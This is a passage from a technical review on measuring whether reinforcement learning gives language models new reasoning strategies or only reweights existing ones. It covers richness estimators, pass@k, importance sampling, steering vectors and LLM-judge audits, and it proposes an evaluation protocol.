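| DeepSeek-V3 | 241 theorems | 203 mathematical concepts |

Li and colleagues also report that the estimates level off at around t = 80. The formula would produce this pattern whether or not a model's knowledge was running out. It uses only items seen up to k times, with k set to 6, 8 or 10, and its smoothing rule lets an item seen once add at most k unseen items to the estimate, however large t becomes. The draws also weren't independent, since a model listing 20 theorems in one response will usually avoid repeats.

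The totals also depended on the prompt and the decoding settings. Clearer instructions, longer lists, a higher temperature and sampling without top-p truncation all raised them.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, applied Good–Turing and Chao1 to prompt fragments, such as "no filler words", that might improve a model's performance on a task. For each of five benchmarks, they generated 180 fragments in three separate runs and grouped them by shared words. With a strict rule for matching fragments, nearly every fragment was a singleton and the estimated missing mass stayed close to 100%. A looser rule gave Chao1 totals between about 191 and 550. They conclude that whether the supply of fragments seems to run out depends on how finely one groups them.

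They also measured how unstable these totals were. For one benchmark the total was 337 with all three runs, but leaving out one run at a time gave totals from 159 to 498. Using a stronger model to propose the fragments raised the total to 1,061. The fragments within a run came from one batch and were not independent, so the usual sampling-error formulas would have understated this uncertainty. They instead repeated the whole sampling and labelling process, which is a better check and one that studies of reasoning strategies could also use.

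*Forking* applied Good–Turing to the training data to predict how often a stretch of text would be followed by a continuation that had never followed it before. The estimate closely matched how this rate changed with the number of times the text had appeared, but it was too low overall. If a similar bias affected two models equally, it would matter less for comparing them than for estimating a total.

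None of these studies counted ways of solving a problem. Li and colleagues considered extending their method to proof techniques but left this as an open problem, because it is hard to identify automatically which techniques a proof uses, and a complex proof often combines several.

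## Testing whether the base model already had a strategy

To decide whether training created a strategy, we have to look for it in the base model. Cheng and colleagues did this when they compared routes. Of the trained model's 3,840 responses, 487 (12.7%) followed a route that none of the 16 base responses to the same question used.

One of the programming questions asks for every position where pattern a appears within distance k of pattern b. All 16 of the base model's responses compare the positions pair by pair. Five of the trained model's responses do the same, but the other 11 use binary search over the positions of b, which avoids checking every pair. If both sets had come from the same model, the chance of all 11 being in the second set would be about 1 in 30,000. Training almost certainly made binary search more common here, even allowing for this example being picked from 240 questions.

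The base model may still have had the route. Its sample contains no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, but 16 samples can't rule out a route that the base model uses up to 17% of the time. Even if it used binary search only 1% of the time, training would have to raise the odds from 1/99 to 11/5, a 218-fold increase, which an increase of 2.7% per step would produce over the run's 200 steps.

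The base model also probably knew the method already. It used binary search in half of its responses to the earlier question about the smallest difference between two numbers. The training problems were all mathematical, so the reward never depended on a program, and training is unlikely to have taught the model binary search from scratch.

The sampling settings may also have kept the route from appearing. Cheng and colleagues trained at temperature 1 without truncation, but drew these samples at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95. Suppose one token determines the route, and during training it has a 10% chance of leading to binary search and a 90% chance of leading to comparing pairs. The lower temperature reduces the 10% to 4.2%, and top-p truncation then removes binary search because comparing pairs already has more than 95% of the probability. The route would therefore never appear in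 the evaluation.

### The missing control

Some of the 487 responses would have counted as following an absent route even if training had changed nothing, because 16 responses are a small sample. The way to find out how many is to draw 16 fresh responses from the base model and compare them with its original 16. If the base model uses its routes with probabilities pᵢ, the expected share of fresh responses on an absent route is

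Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)¹⁶

For a trained model that uses the same routes with probabilities qᵢ, it is

Σ qᵢ (1 − pᵢ)¹⁶

Here is an invented case in which both models have the same five routes:

| | Main route | Four rare routes | Responses on a route absent from the first 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, fresh sample | 80% | 5% each | 8.8% |
| Trained model | 60% | 10% each | 17.6% |

Half of the 17.6% is the base model's ordinary variation, and the rest is reweighting. Without the first row, the figure would look like a large amount of new behaviour.

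Cheng and colleagues don't report this control, but they could estimate it from labels they already have. The expected share for the base model is its missing mass, the probability that a new response follows a route not yet sampled. The Good–Turing method estimates this as the number of singletons (routes that appear only once) divided by the number of responses. The published average is 3.24 routes per question. When 16 responses follow fewer than 16 routes, at least one route must repeat, so singletons average at most about 2.2 per question. The base model's own rate is therefore roughly between zero and 14%, and chance could explain anywhere from none to all of the reported 12.7%.

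Literature searches up to December 2026 found no study that applies Good–Turing or Chao1 to the strategies of a base model and its trained version. The closest are Spangher and colleagues' work on prompt fragments and Li and colleagues' work on theorem names.

A fresh base sample also helps with labelling errors. If a judge labels all the responses together, without being shown which model produced each one, and too readily treats variants of one route as different routes, it will find false new routes in the fresh base responses too.

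Claims about lost strategies need the same control. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) trained a model to write database queries and drew 128 samples per question. On their main benchmark, GRPO and three other methods retained 34–39% of the base model's correct strategies. Their own method, which keeps training the model on a stored archive of varied base solutions, retained 62%. The comparison between methods is fair, but a second set of 128 base samples wouldn't contain all the original strategies either. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 128 is missing from 37% of such sets. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting its claims to how concentrated the samples are.

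### How rare a strategy training can find

Even if the trained model shows more absent routes than a fresh base sample, reweighting could still explain the difference, as in the table above. How much this possibility matters depends on how rare a strategy can be and still benefit from training.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games. In each game a familiar tool usually removes an obstacle. Sometimes the rule has changed and only another tool works, so the player should switch after two failures. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining games showed a timely switch. When timely switches made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at 1 in 232 did.

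Whether a run learned to switch was best predicted by the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Half the runs learned when this number was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

The training run by Cheng and colleagues sampled 102,400 groups of 16 responses. If the same threshold applied, a generally useful strategy that succeeded once in 47,000 attempts would have an even chance of being amplified. We would need about 140,000 samples from the base model for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures are rough, because the threshold depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model. Still, 16 samples are far too few to rule out every strategy that training could amplify.

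The puzzle experiments also show that a strategy can spread between problems. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to it for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned the general skill of switching after failure from the other rules. A strategy can therefore become common on a question even if it never appeared in the base model's answers or the training samples for that question. A search for its origin should also include the base model's answers to related questions.

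The most direct test is to draw thousands more responses from the base model and look for the one strategy in dispute. This is easier than counting strategies because the judge only has to answer yes or no. People should still read the positive cases, because a judge that wrongly answers yes once in 1,000 responses will produce about ten false positives in a sample of 10,000. Finding no real case in 10,000 would put the strategy's probability below about 0.03%, but that limit is still well above one in 47,000.

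### The perplexity test

Yue and colleagues tried to answer the question without finding the same solution in both samples. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and collected 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, 16 from its trained version and 8 from OpenAI's o1. They then measured how well the base model predicted each response, using perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

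T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the base model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities was one half.

The trained model's responses had perplexities under the base model that were in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was very likely to generate the trained model's responses, and that its distribution already contained all the trained model's reasoning paths.

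The result shows that, on average, the base model predicted the trained model's tokens well on these two problems. But the conclusion about reasoning paths is much too strong, because perplexity is an average over all tokens and a choice of strategy may depend on only a few. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20, and we replace an opening that the base model was certain to write with one that it would write once in a billion attempts, leaving the rest equally predictable. This adds ln(10⁹), or about 20.7, to the sum of the negative log-probabilities, but averaged over 1,000 tokens, it raises the perplexity only to about 1.225. A solution could therefore have low perplexity even if the base model would almost never choose its strategy, as long as the trained model carried out that strategy in ordinary sentences.

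The opposite mistake is also possible, since a familiar strategy in unusual wording has a high perplexity. A strategy's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that use it:

P(s | x) = Σ P(y | x), over all responses y that use s

Any single long solution has a minute probability, and knowing it doesn't help unless we also know how much probability the other texts contribute.

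It would be more useful to look at the individual tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. Altabaa and Lafferty observe that once a response commits to an approach, many of its later tokens follow almost automatically. When they train a model to separate strategies, they therefore give more weight to tokens that are improbable under the base model, because the choices between strategies tend to occur there. A researcher could use the same scores to find the improbable passages in a trained model's solution, then read them to see whether they contain a new idea or only new wording.

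### Weighting samples by their likelihood

Importance sampling estimates how often something happens under one distribution by sampling from another where it is more common. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it to estimate how often random inputs make a model produce a rare token. Plain sampling seldom finds such inputs, so the method searches a narrower set, where it finds them faster, and weights the results to correct for the change.

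The same idea could be used to estimate how often a base model uses a strategy that its trained version uses frequently. The method below is derived from the basic identity, not taken from a published test on strategies.

Let p(y) be the probability of response y under the base model, q(y) its probability under the trained model, and S the set of responses that use the strategy. The base model's probability of using the strategy is

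b = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) × p(y)/q(y), over all y in S

The second sum is an average over the trained model's responses. So we can draw n responses from the trained model, give each one that uses the strategy a weight of w = p(y)/q(y), give the others a weight of zero, and take the mean:

b ≈ (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ)

Both models can supply the probabilities, so this estimate needs no samples from the base model. It is unbiased as long as the trained model's decoder doesn't truncate.

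The difficulty is variance. Suppose both models express a strategy in two wordings, A and B:

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the trained model | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Probability under the base model | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 9.9 |

The right answer is 1%. But if we sample 100 responses from the trained model, there is a 90% chance that none uses wording B, and the estimate is then about 0.01%, a hundred times too low. If wording B turns up once, the estimate is about 10%, ten times too high.

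Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over solutions that use the strategy. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens, D is 10 and we need about 22,000 solutions. At 0.05 per token, D is 50 and we need about 5 × 10²¹. The variance may not be a useful guide to sample size, because rare and very large weights dominate it. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case where the mean squared error is infinite even though D is finite.

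Weighting only the opening of each response would greatly reduce the number of solutions we need. If the first 50 tokens make the strategy clear, we can leave the later tokens out of both probabilities, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. At 0.05 per token, D falls to 2.5, and a dozen or so solutions might be enough. This wouldn't work for responses that try several methods and settle on one near the end.

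A high importance-weighted estimate can show that the base model already had a strategy, even if the estimate is noisy. The estimate can't be negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the base model's probability is above 1 in 20,000. A very low estimate doesn't show that the base model lacked the strategy, because the estimate is also usually very low when the sample has missed the large weights.

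Likelihoods can also improve estimates of missing mass. *Estimating the missing mass, partition function or evidence* (Braams, 2026) adapts Good–Turing to cases where every sampled item comes with its probability. The method needs some items to appear more than once. Complete solutions almost never do, but short plans of a few words might. Because a language model's probabilities add up to 1, the missing mass for these plans is 1 minus the total probability of the different plans already seen.

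### Giving the base model the plan

A base model may be able to carry out a strategy that it rarely chooses. We can test this by describing the strategy in the prompt and seeing whether the model succeeds.

Moussa and colleagues did something close to this when they built their archive of database queries. For each of 1,000 questions, a second model proposed suitable approaches from a list of 24. The base model then received the question, one of these approaches and usually a correct query to work from, preferably one that used a different approach. A program ran each new query and kept it only if the result was right.

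The first 8,000 unguided samples filled 1,132 cells, where a cell is a combination of question, approach and query structure. Another 64,000 attempts, this time with guidance, raised the total to 2,708. Some of that growth would have come from extra sampling alone, so a second archive, made from 72,000 unguided attempts, served as a comparison. Two solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time in the guided archive and 45.5% in the unguided one. The base model could evidently write many correct queries of kinds it seldom produced without guidance.

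Such results are evidence about how well the base model executes a strategy. They don't show that it would have found the strategy alone, because the prompt may supply the hardest part. For the question about patterns a and b, "use binary search on the positions of b" is most of the solution. A good test would start with only the name of a method, add detail gradually, and use an irrelevant plan of the same length as a control. If the base model fails even with the full plan and the trained model succeeds with it, training has improved execution, whether or not it also changed which strategy the model chooses.

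### Steering the base model from inside

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) gave base models hints by adding vectors to their internal activations. They sorted a trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they fitted a vector that makes the base model more likely to choose the same next token as the trained model.

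In the test, the base model generates the solution while the trained model processes the same text. Where the two would choose different tokens, the trained model's activations determine which vector is added to the base model's activations. If this closes most of the accuracy gap between the two models, the trained model has probably learned when to use kinds of reasoning that the base model could already do.

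For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the method recovered about 76% of the gap on average, although the result varied a good deal:

| Size of both models (parameters) | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for distilled models, but that average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%. The difference between the two kinds of training is large with either figure, which fits the idea that distillation can add ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

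The recovery depends on the specific vectors. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, replacing them with random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 76%. The vectors were fitted to the trained model's tokens, so they could carry some new information into the base model, though a handful of vectors can't hold many solutions. Part of the gap may also have nothing to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7-billion model's 71.5%, which suggests that some of its failures came from formatting or not stopping at the right point. On the harder MATH problems, 40% to 51% of the gap remained unexplained for the two larger pairs, which could reflect new ability or a weakness of the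 method. Venhoff and colleagues say the same about the low recovery for distilled models.

The kinds of sentence studied are also not strategies in the sense used here, since a base model that checks its work when nudged may still never use binary search.

### A protocol

None of these tests is enough alone, but together they could settle most individual cases. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the questions, the definition of a strategy and the prompt before drawing any samples. Sample both models at temperature 1 without truncation, or at whatever settings the training used.
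2. For each question, draw two separate sets of responses from the base model and one from the trained model, all the same size. Sixty-four per set is a reasonable start.
3. Mix the three sets and have a judge label them together, without knowing which model wrote what. Have people check every strategy that appears in only one set.
4. Calculate the share of trained responses whose strategy is absent from the first base set, and the same share for the second base set. The difference is the excess due to training. Resample the questions to get a confidence interval, and repeat the analysis with correct answers only.
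5. Repeat with several training runs, because a rare strategy may take off in one and not in another.
6. For each strategy that is common after training and absent from both base sets, draw about 10,000 new base responses and search them for it. Search answers to related questions too.
7. Weight the openings of the trained model's responses by the two models' likelihoods. Divide the estimate by 20 to get a lower bound on the base model's probability.
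8. Give both models the plan in increasing detail, with an irrelevant plan as a control. Record separately whether each model follows the plan and whether it gets the right answer.

The results for a given strategy would then support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The new base samples contain the strategy | The base model had it, and training made it more common |
| The samples don't contain it, but the likelihoods give a useful lower bound | The base model had it at a low probability |
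| Neither test finds it, but the base model can carry out the plan | Expansion at that sampling budget, mainly in choosing the strategy |
| Neither test finds it, and only the trained model can carry out the plan | Expansion at that sampling budget, including the ability to execute the strategy |

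## What pass@k measures and where it misleads

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from counting solved problems, not strategies. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) still describes this kind of coverage as the primary measure of a model's reasoning capacity. Pass@k is much easier to compute than a strategy count because a program grades the answers and nobody has to decide whether two solutions share an idea.

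### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

We don't know p, and drawing just k samples gives only a yes or a no. Evaluators therefore draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong answers. The share of choices with at least one right answer is the estimate:

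pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 2 of 10 samples are right and k is 5, the pass@k estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Like rarefaction, it is unbiased, and averaging over every possible choice of k samples reduces the noise.

Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates pass@k on average, especially when k is close to n. In the example, it gives 67%. For a problem that a model solves on average once in 1,024 attempts, the true pass@1024 is 63%, but the estimate would average 47% with 1,024 samples.

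Pass@k also has to be calculated separately for each problem and then averaged. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%.

Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any sample was right and 0 otherwise, so the curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

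### Solved problems as species

The pass@k estimator is rarefaction with only one kind of item, "correct". Replacing the strategy's count nᵢ with c in the formula for cov@N gives pass@k. U@k, a measure used by Moussa and colleagues, connects the two. It is the expected number of distinct correct strategies among k samples, and it equals pass@k when all the correct answers to a question use the same strategy.

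Adding up over a benchmark gives a second link to ecology. Let a round be one attempt at every problem, and suppose the model solves problem i in cᵢ of n rounds. The expected number of different problems it solves in k randomly chosen rounds is

Σ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

This is pass@k multiplied by the number of problems. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give an equivalent formula for surveys in which ecologists set out traps or make repeated visits and record which species they detect each time. A pass@k curve is therefore a species accumulation curve, with rounds as visits and solved problems as species. (This link is a derivation from the two formulas, not a result taken from a study of benchmarks.)

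It follows that Chao2, the richness estimator for such surveys, gives a lower bound on how many problems a model can solve at all. If the model solves Q1 problems in exactly one round and Q2 in exactly two, then

Chao2 = problems solved so far + ((n − 1)/n) × Q1² / (2 Q2)

Here is an invented case with 100 problems and 64 rounds:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 70 | 68 |
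| Solved in exactly one round (Q1) | 8 | 2 |
| Solved in exactly two rounds (Q2) | 5 | 2 |
| Chao2 | 76.3 | 69.0 |
| 95% confidence interval | 71.3 to 99.5 | 68.1 to 78.9 |

The models differ by 2 points in pass@64, but the base model's curve is still climbing. The last step of an accumulation curve always equals Q1/n, the number of problems solved in exactly one round divided by the number of rounds, so the base model was gaining a new problem about every 8 rounds and the trained model about every 32. The Chao2 estimates of how many problems each model can solve differ by 7. The intervals around those estimates, from Chao and Colwell's formula, overlap so much that these data wouldn't establish a difference.

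The phrase "at all" also needs care, because without truncation both models have some chance of solving all 100 problems. Like Chao1, Chao2 can't account for very rare successes. Chao and Colwell show that Chao2 is nearly unbiased if the undetected species are, on average, about as easy to detect as those seen once. Unsolved problems are probably harder to solve than those solved once, so the bound will usually be too low.

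Chao2 can also estimate that nothing is missing when something probably is missing. If Q2 is zero, the added term becomes ((n − 1)/n) × Q1(Q1 − 1)/2, which is zero when Q1 is 1. Żatuchin (2026) ran into this problem in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, after asking six AI systems 50 shopping questions, 15 times each, and counting the brands they named. For one system, 12 of the 50 questions had one brand seen once and none seen twice. A benchmark of 30 problems could easily produce Q1 = 1 and Q2 = 0 as well.

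### The problems that decide pass@k

At large k, pass@k depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1/k. The table shows what happens to pass@256 when training halves a problem's success rate:

| Success rate before | pass@256 before | pass@256 after halving |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 in 26 | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 256 | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 1 in 2,560 | 9.5% | 4.9% |

The model still solves the first problem almost every time, and it rarely solved the last one to begin with. A small proportional change in p, the success rate per attempt, changes pass@k most when p is exactly 1/k.

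Dragoi and colleagues prove a more general version. Let G(τ) be the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Then

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

So pass@k is a weighted average of G over all thresholds. The weights are equal at k = 1, but at k = 256, 95% of the weight is on thresholds below 1.2%, the detection limit for 256 samples.

Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting G itself, which they call Cover@τ. On one set of probability problems that differed from the training problems, the starting model clearly had the best pass@k at large budgets. It also did well on Cover@τ at thresholds below 1%, but its score was much lower at a threshold of 2.5%. Cover@τ usefully shows that many of the model's successes were on problems it rarely solved. But it doesn't help much in deciding between reweighting and expansion, because training that only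 made old strategies more frequent would also raise Cover@τ at high thresholds.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve, from k = 1 to k = 256, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

### Guessing

A high pass@16 on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four options each, is almost no evidence of ability, because 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

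Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k on questions without listed options, though to a lesser degree. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. If a model could narrow the answer down to 100 plausible numbers, 128 guesses would include it 72% of the time. In one test set used by Dragoi and colleagues, the problems had only 30 different answers, and the starting model reached a pass@k of 100% at 8,192 attempts.

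Yue and colleagues tried to remove guessable problems from AIME 2024 by having Qwen2.5-7B-Base answer without reasoning and dropping the problems it got right occasionally but in fewer than about 5% of attempts. That left 18 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves kept a similar shape. The filter is rough, since a model may guess differently after partly correct reasoning than when it answers immediately. Programming gives a better check because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues found the same general pattern there.

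### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution by Qwen2.5-32B to an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The problem asks for the greatest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD for every such rhombus. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would have given 960. It then put a corner in the wrong place, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

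Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K to exclude such cases. CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. The metric uses the same estimator, but c counts only samples with a right answer and reasoning that a judge approves. The judge is a model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that checks for errors and missing steps and gives a yes or no. Wen and colleagues run it three times on each solution and report results for solutions approved at least once, in a majority of checks, and every time.

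On ordinary pass@K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with and sometimes overtook a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model needed only a few attempts to succeed. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

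They also offer a proof that rewarding only answers tends to improve reasoning, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 30% of a model's samples reason soundly, and that sound samples are right 90% of the time and flawed ones 20%. In a large group of samples, sound reasoning then has an average advantage of +1.00 and flawed reasoning −0.43, so training favours sound reasoning. This mechanism is a form of reweighting. But if the CoT-Pass@K gap is real, the trained model finds sound solutions within 1,024 attempts to some problems where the base model finds none, which is expansion at that budget.

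The main objection concerns the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions by recent models and damaged them in controlled ways. The table shows how often three judges approved the results:

| | Original 8B judge | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited solution | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 93% | 98% |
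| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 62% | 25% | 54% |

None of the judges detected the changed number. The two larger judges responded mostly to a mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer, and the original judge approved most solutions even when the answer was wrong.

These results don't refute Wen and colleagues. A judge that misses errors would approve more of the base model's flawed solutions, which would narrow the gap. A single altered digit is also harder to spot than a rhombus treated as a square. The judge could have created the gap only by wrongly rejecting the base model's sound solutions, perhaps because they were terse or untidy, and the audit provides less evidence about that.

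CoT-Pass@k seems to be becoming less useful. Taşaltı and colleagues found that pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family Wen and colleagues studied, but by only 4.1 points for newer models. One judge approved 62% of the correct answers from the older models and 95% of those from the newer ones.

Base models have looked better when researchers read solutions by hand. Yue and colleagues checked problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after applying the guessing filter and excluding one unclear case, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that most correct answers in a random sample rested on valid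 reasoning, especially at larger k, but gives no counts.

The GSM8K result is fairly convincing for easy problems. On AIME, where Wen and colleagues found their gap, a result of 5 out of 6 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The studies also used base models of different sizes, so both could be right.

### Benchmarks of thirty problems

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that accuracy on small benchmarks varied by as much as 15 points between seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

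Drawing many samples per problem makes pass@1 quite stable, but pass@k can still be noisy when k equals n, the number of samples per problem. Suppose a model has a success rate of 1/k on 6 of the 30 problems and always or never solves each of the others. Chance alone then gives its pass@k a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so a lead of two problems could easily be luck. Drawing several times more samples than the largest k would reduce this noise.

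More sampling on the current problems would not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 of them, because a different year's competition might contain more problems that suit one model.

### Settings that change the score

**Temperature.** Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. The best setting may differ between models. Yue and colleagues report that their base model got worse above a temperature of 1, while the trained model's results hardly changed. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A stricter test would choose the best temperature for each model at each k, using problems that aren't in the evaluation.

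A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit on English AIME problems from 16,384 tokens to 65,536, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. At the lower limit, the same models appeared far better in Turkish (85.0%) than in English because their English responses were cut off more often. With extended reasoning switched off, they did slightly better in English. Reinforcement learning often makes responses longer, so a tight limit could hide a trained model's ability to solve a problem.

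A base model may solve a problem but write the answer in a form the checker doesn't recognise. Training soon corrects this, and the improvement can look like new ability. Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples. They found that the base model often formatted its answers badly but got the format right often enough over many samples, so formatting errors distort pass@k less at large k than at small k. Tu and colleagues note that changes in prompt templates and dataset versions can shift accuracy by several points. They also criticise comparisons that give the trained model many attempts and the base model only one or a few.

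**Contamination.** If a benchmark's problems were in the pretraining data, a base model may recall an answer without being able to derive it. At large k, even weak recall can be enough, because a single success in a thousand attempts counts. Wen and colleagues found an especially clear gap in CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2025, which took place after their base model's training cutoff. Dragoi and colleagues reduced the risk by using program-generated problems.

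### A second strategy for a solved problem

Even a perfect measurement of pass@k can miss changes in a model's reasoning strategies. If a model already solves a problem every time, training could add a strategy or remove all but one without changing its pass@k of 100%.

The database-query experiment by Moussa and colleagues shows that models with similar pass@k can differ in how many correct strategies they find. The model trained with their own method reached a pass@128 of 74.8%, and the one trained with MaxRL, which gives more weight to hard questions, reached 73.7%. But the first produced an average of 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question and the second 6.2, with strategies defined by the structure of the query.

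## Pass@k before and after reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, an open project that ran GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets and rewarded only correct answers.

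The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew. The same pattern appeared in a programming model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems and in a model trained on geometry problems with diagrams.

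The trained models also solved almost nothing that the base models had missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published excerpt of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one 20, with four losses and one gain. Together, the two sets show eight losses and one gain. If training had made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and at least eight of the nine changes would be losses about 2% of the time.

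### Six algorithms and a longer run

To compare training algorithms, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500:

| | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
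| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 96.4% |

Three of the six RL-trained models match or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH at k = 256, and all six beat it on MATH500, so these figures don't show base models overtaking RL-trained ones. Most of the differences are too small to interpret. If 80 of the 821 problems had an even chance of a success within 256 attempts, two identical models would typically differ by about six problems, or 0.8 percentage points.

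The fall came later. GRPO's figures in the table match those of its 150-step checkpoint, and the study followed that run to step 450. With 128 problems per step and only 2,000 to draw on, the model went through the whole training set about 29 times:

| GRPO steps | Passes over the data | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 | Training-set pass@1 | Training-set pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
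| 150 | 10 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 19 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 29 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

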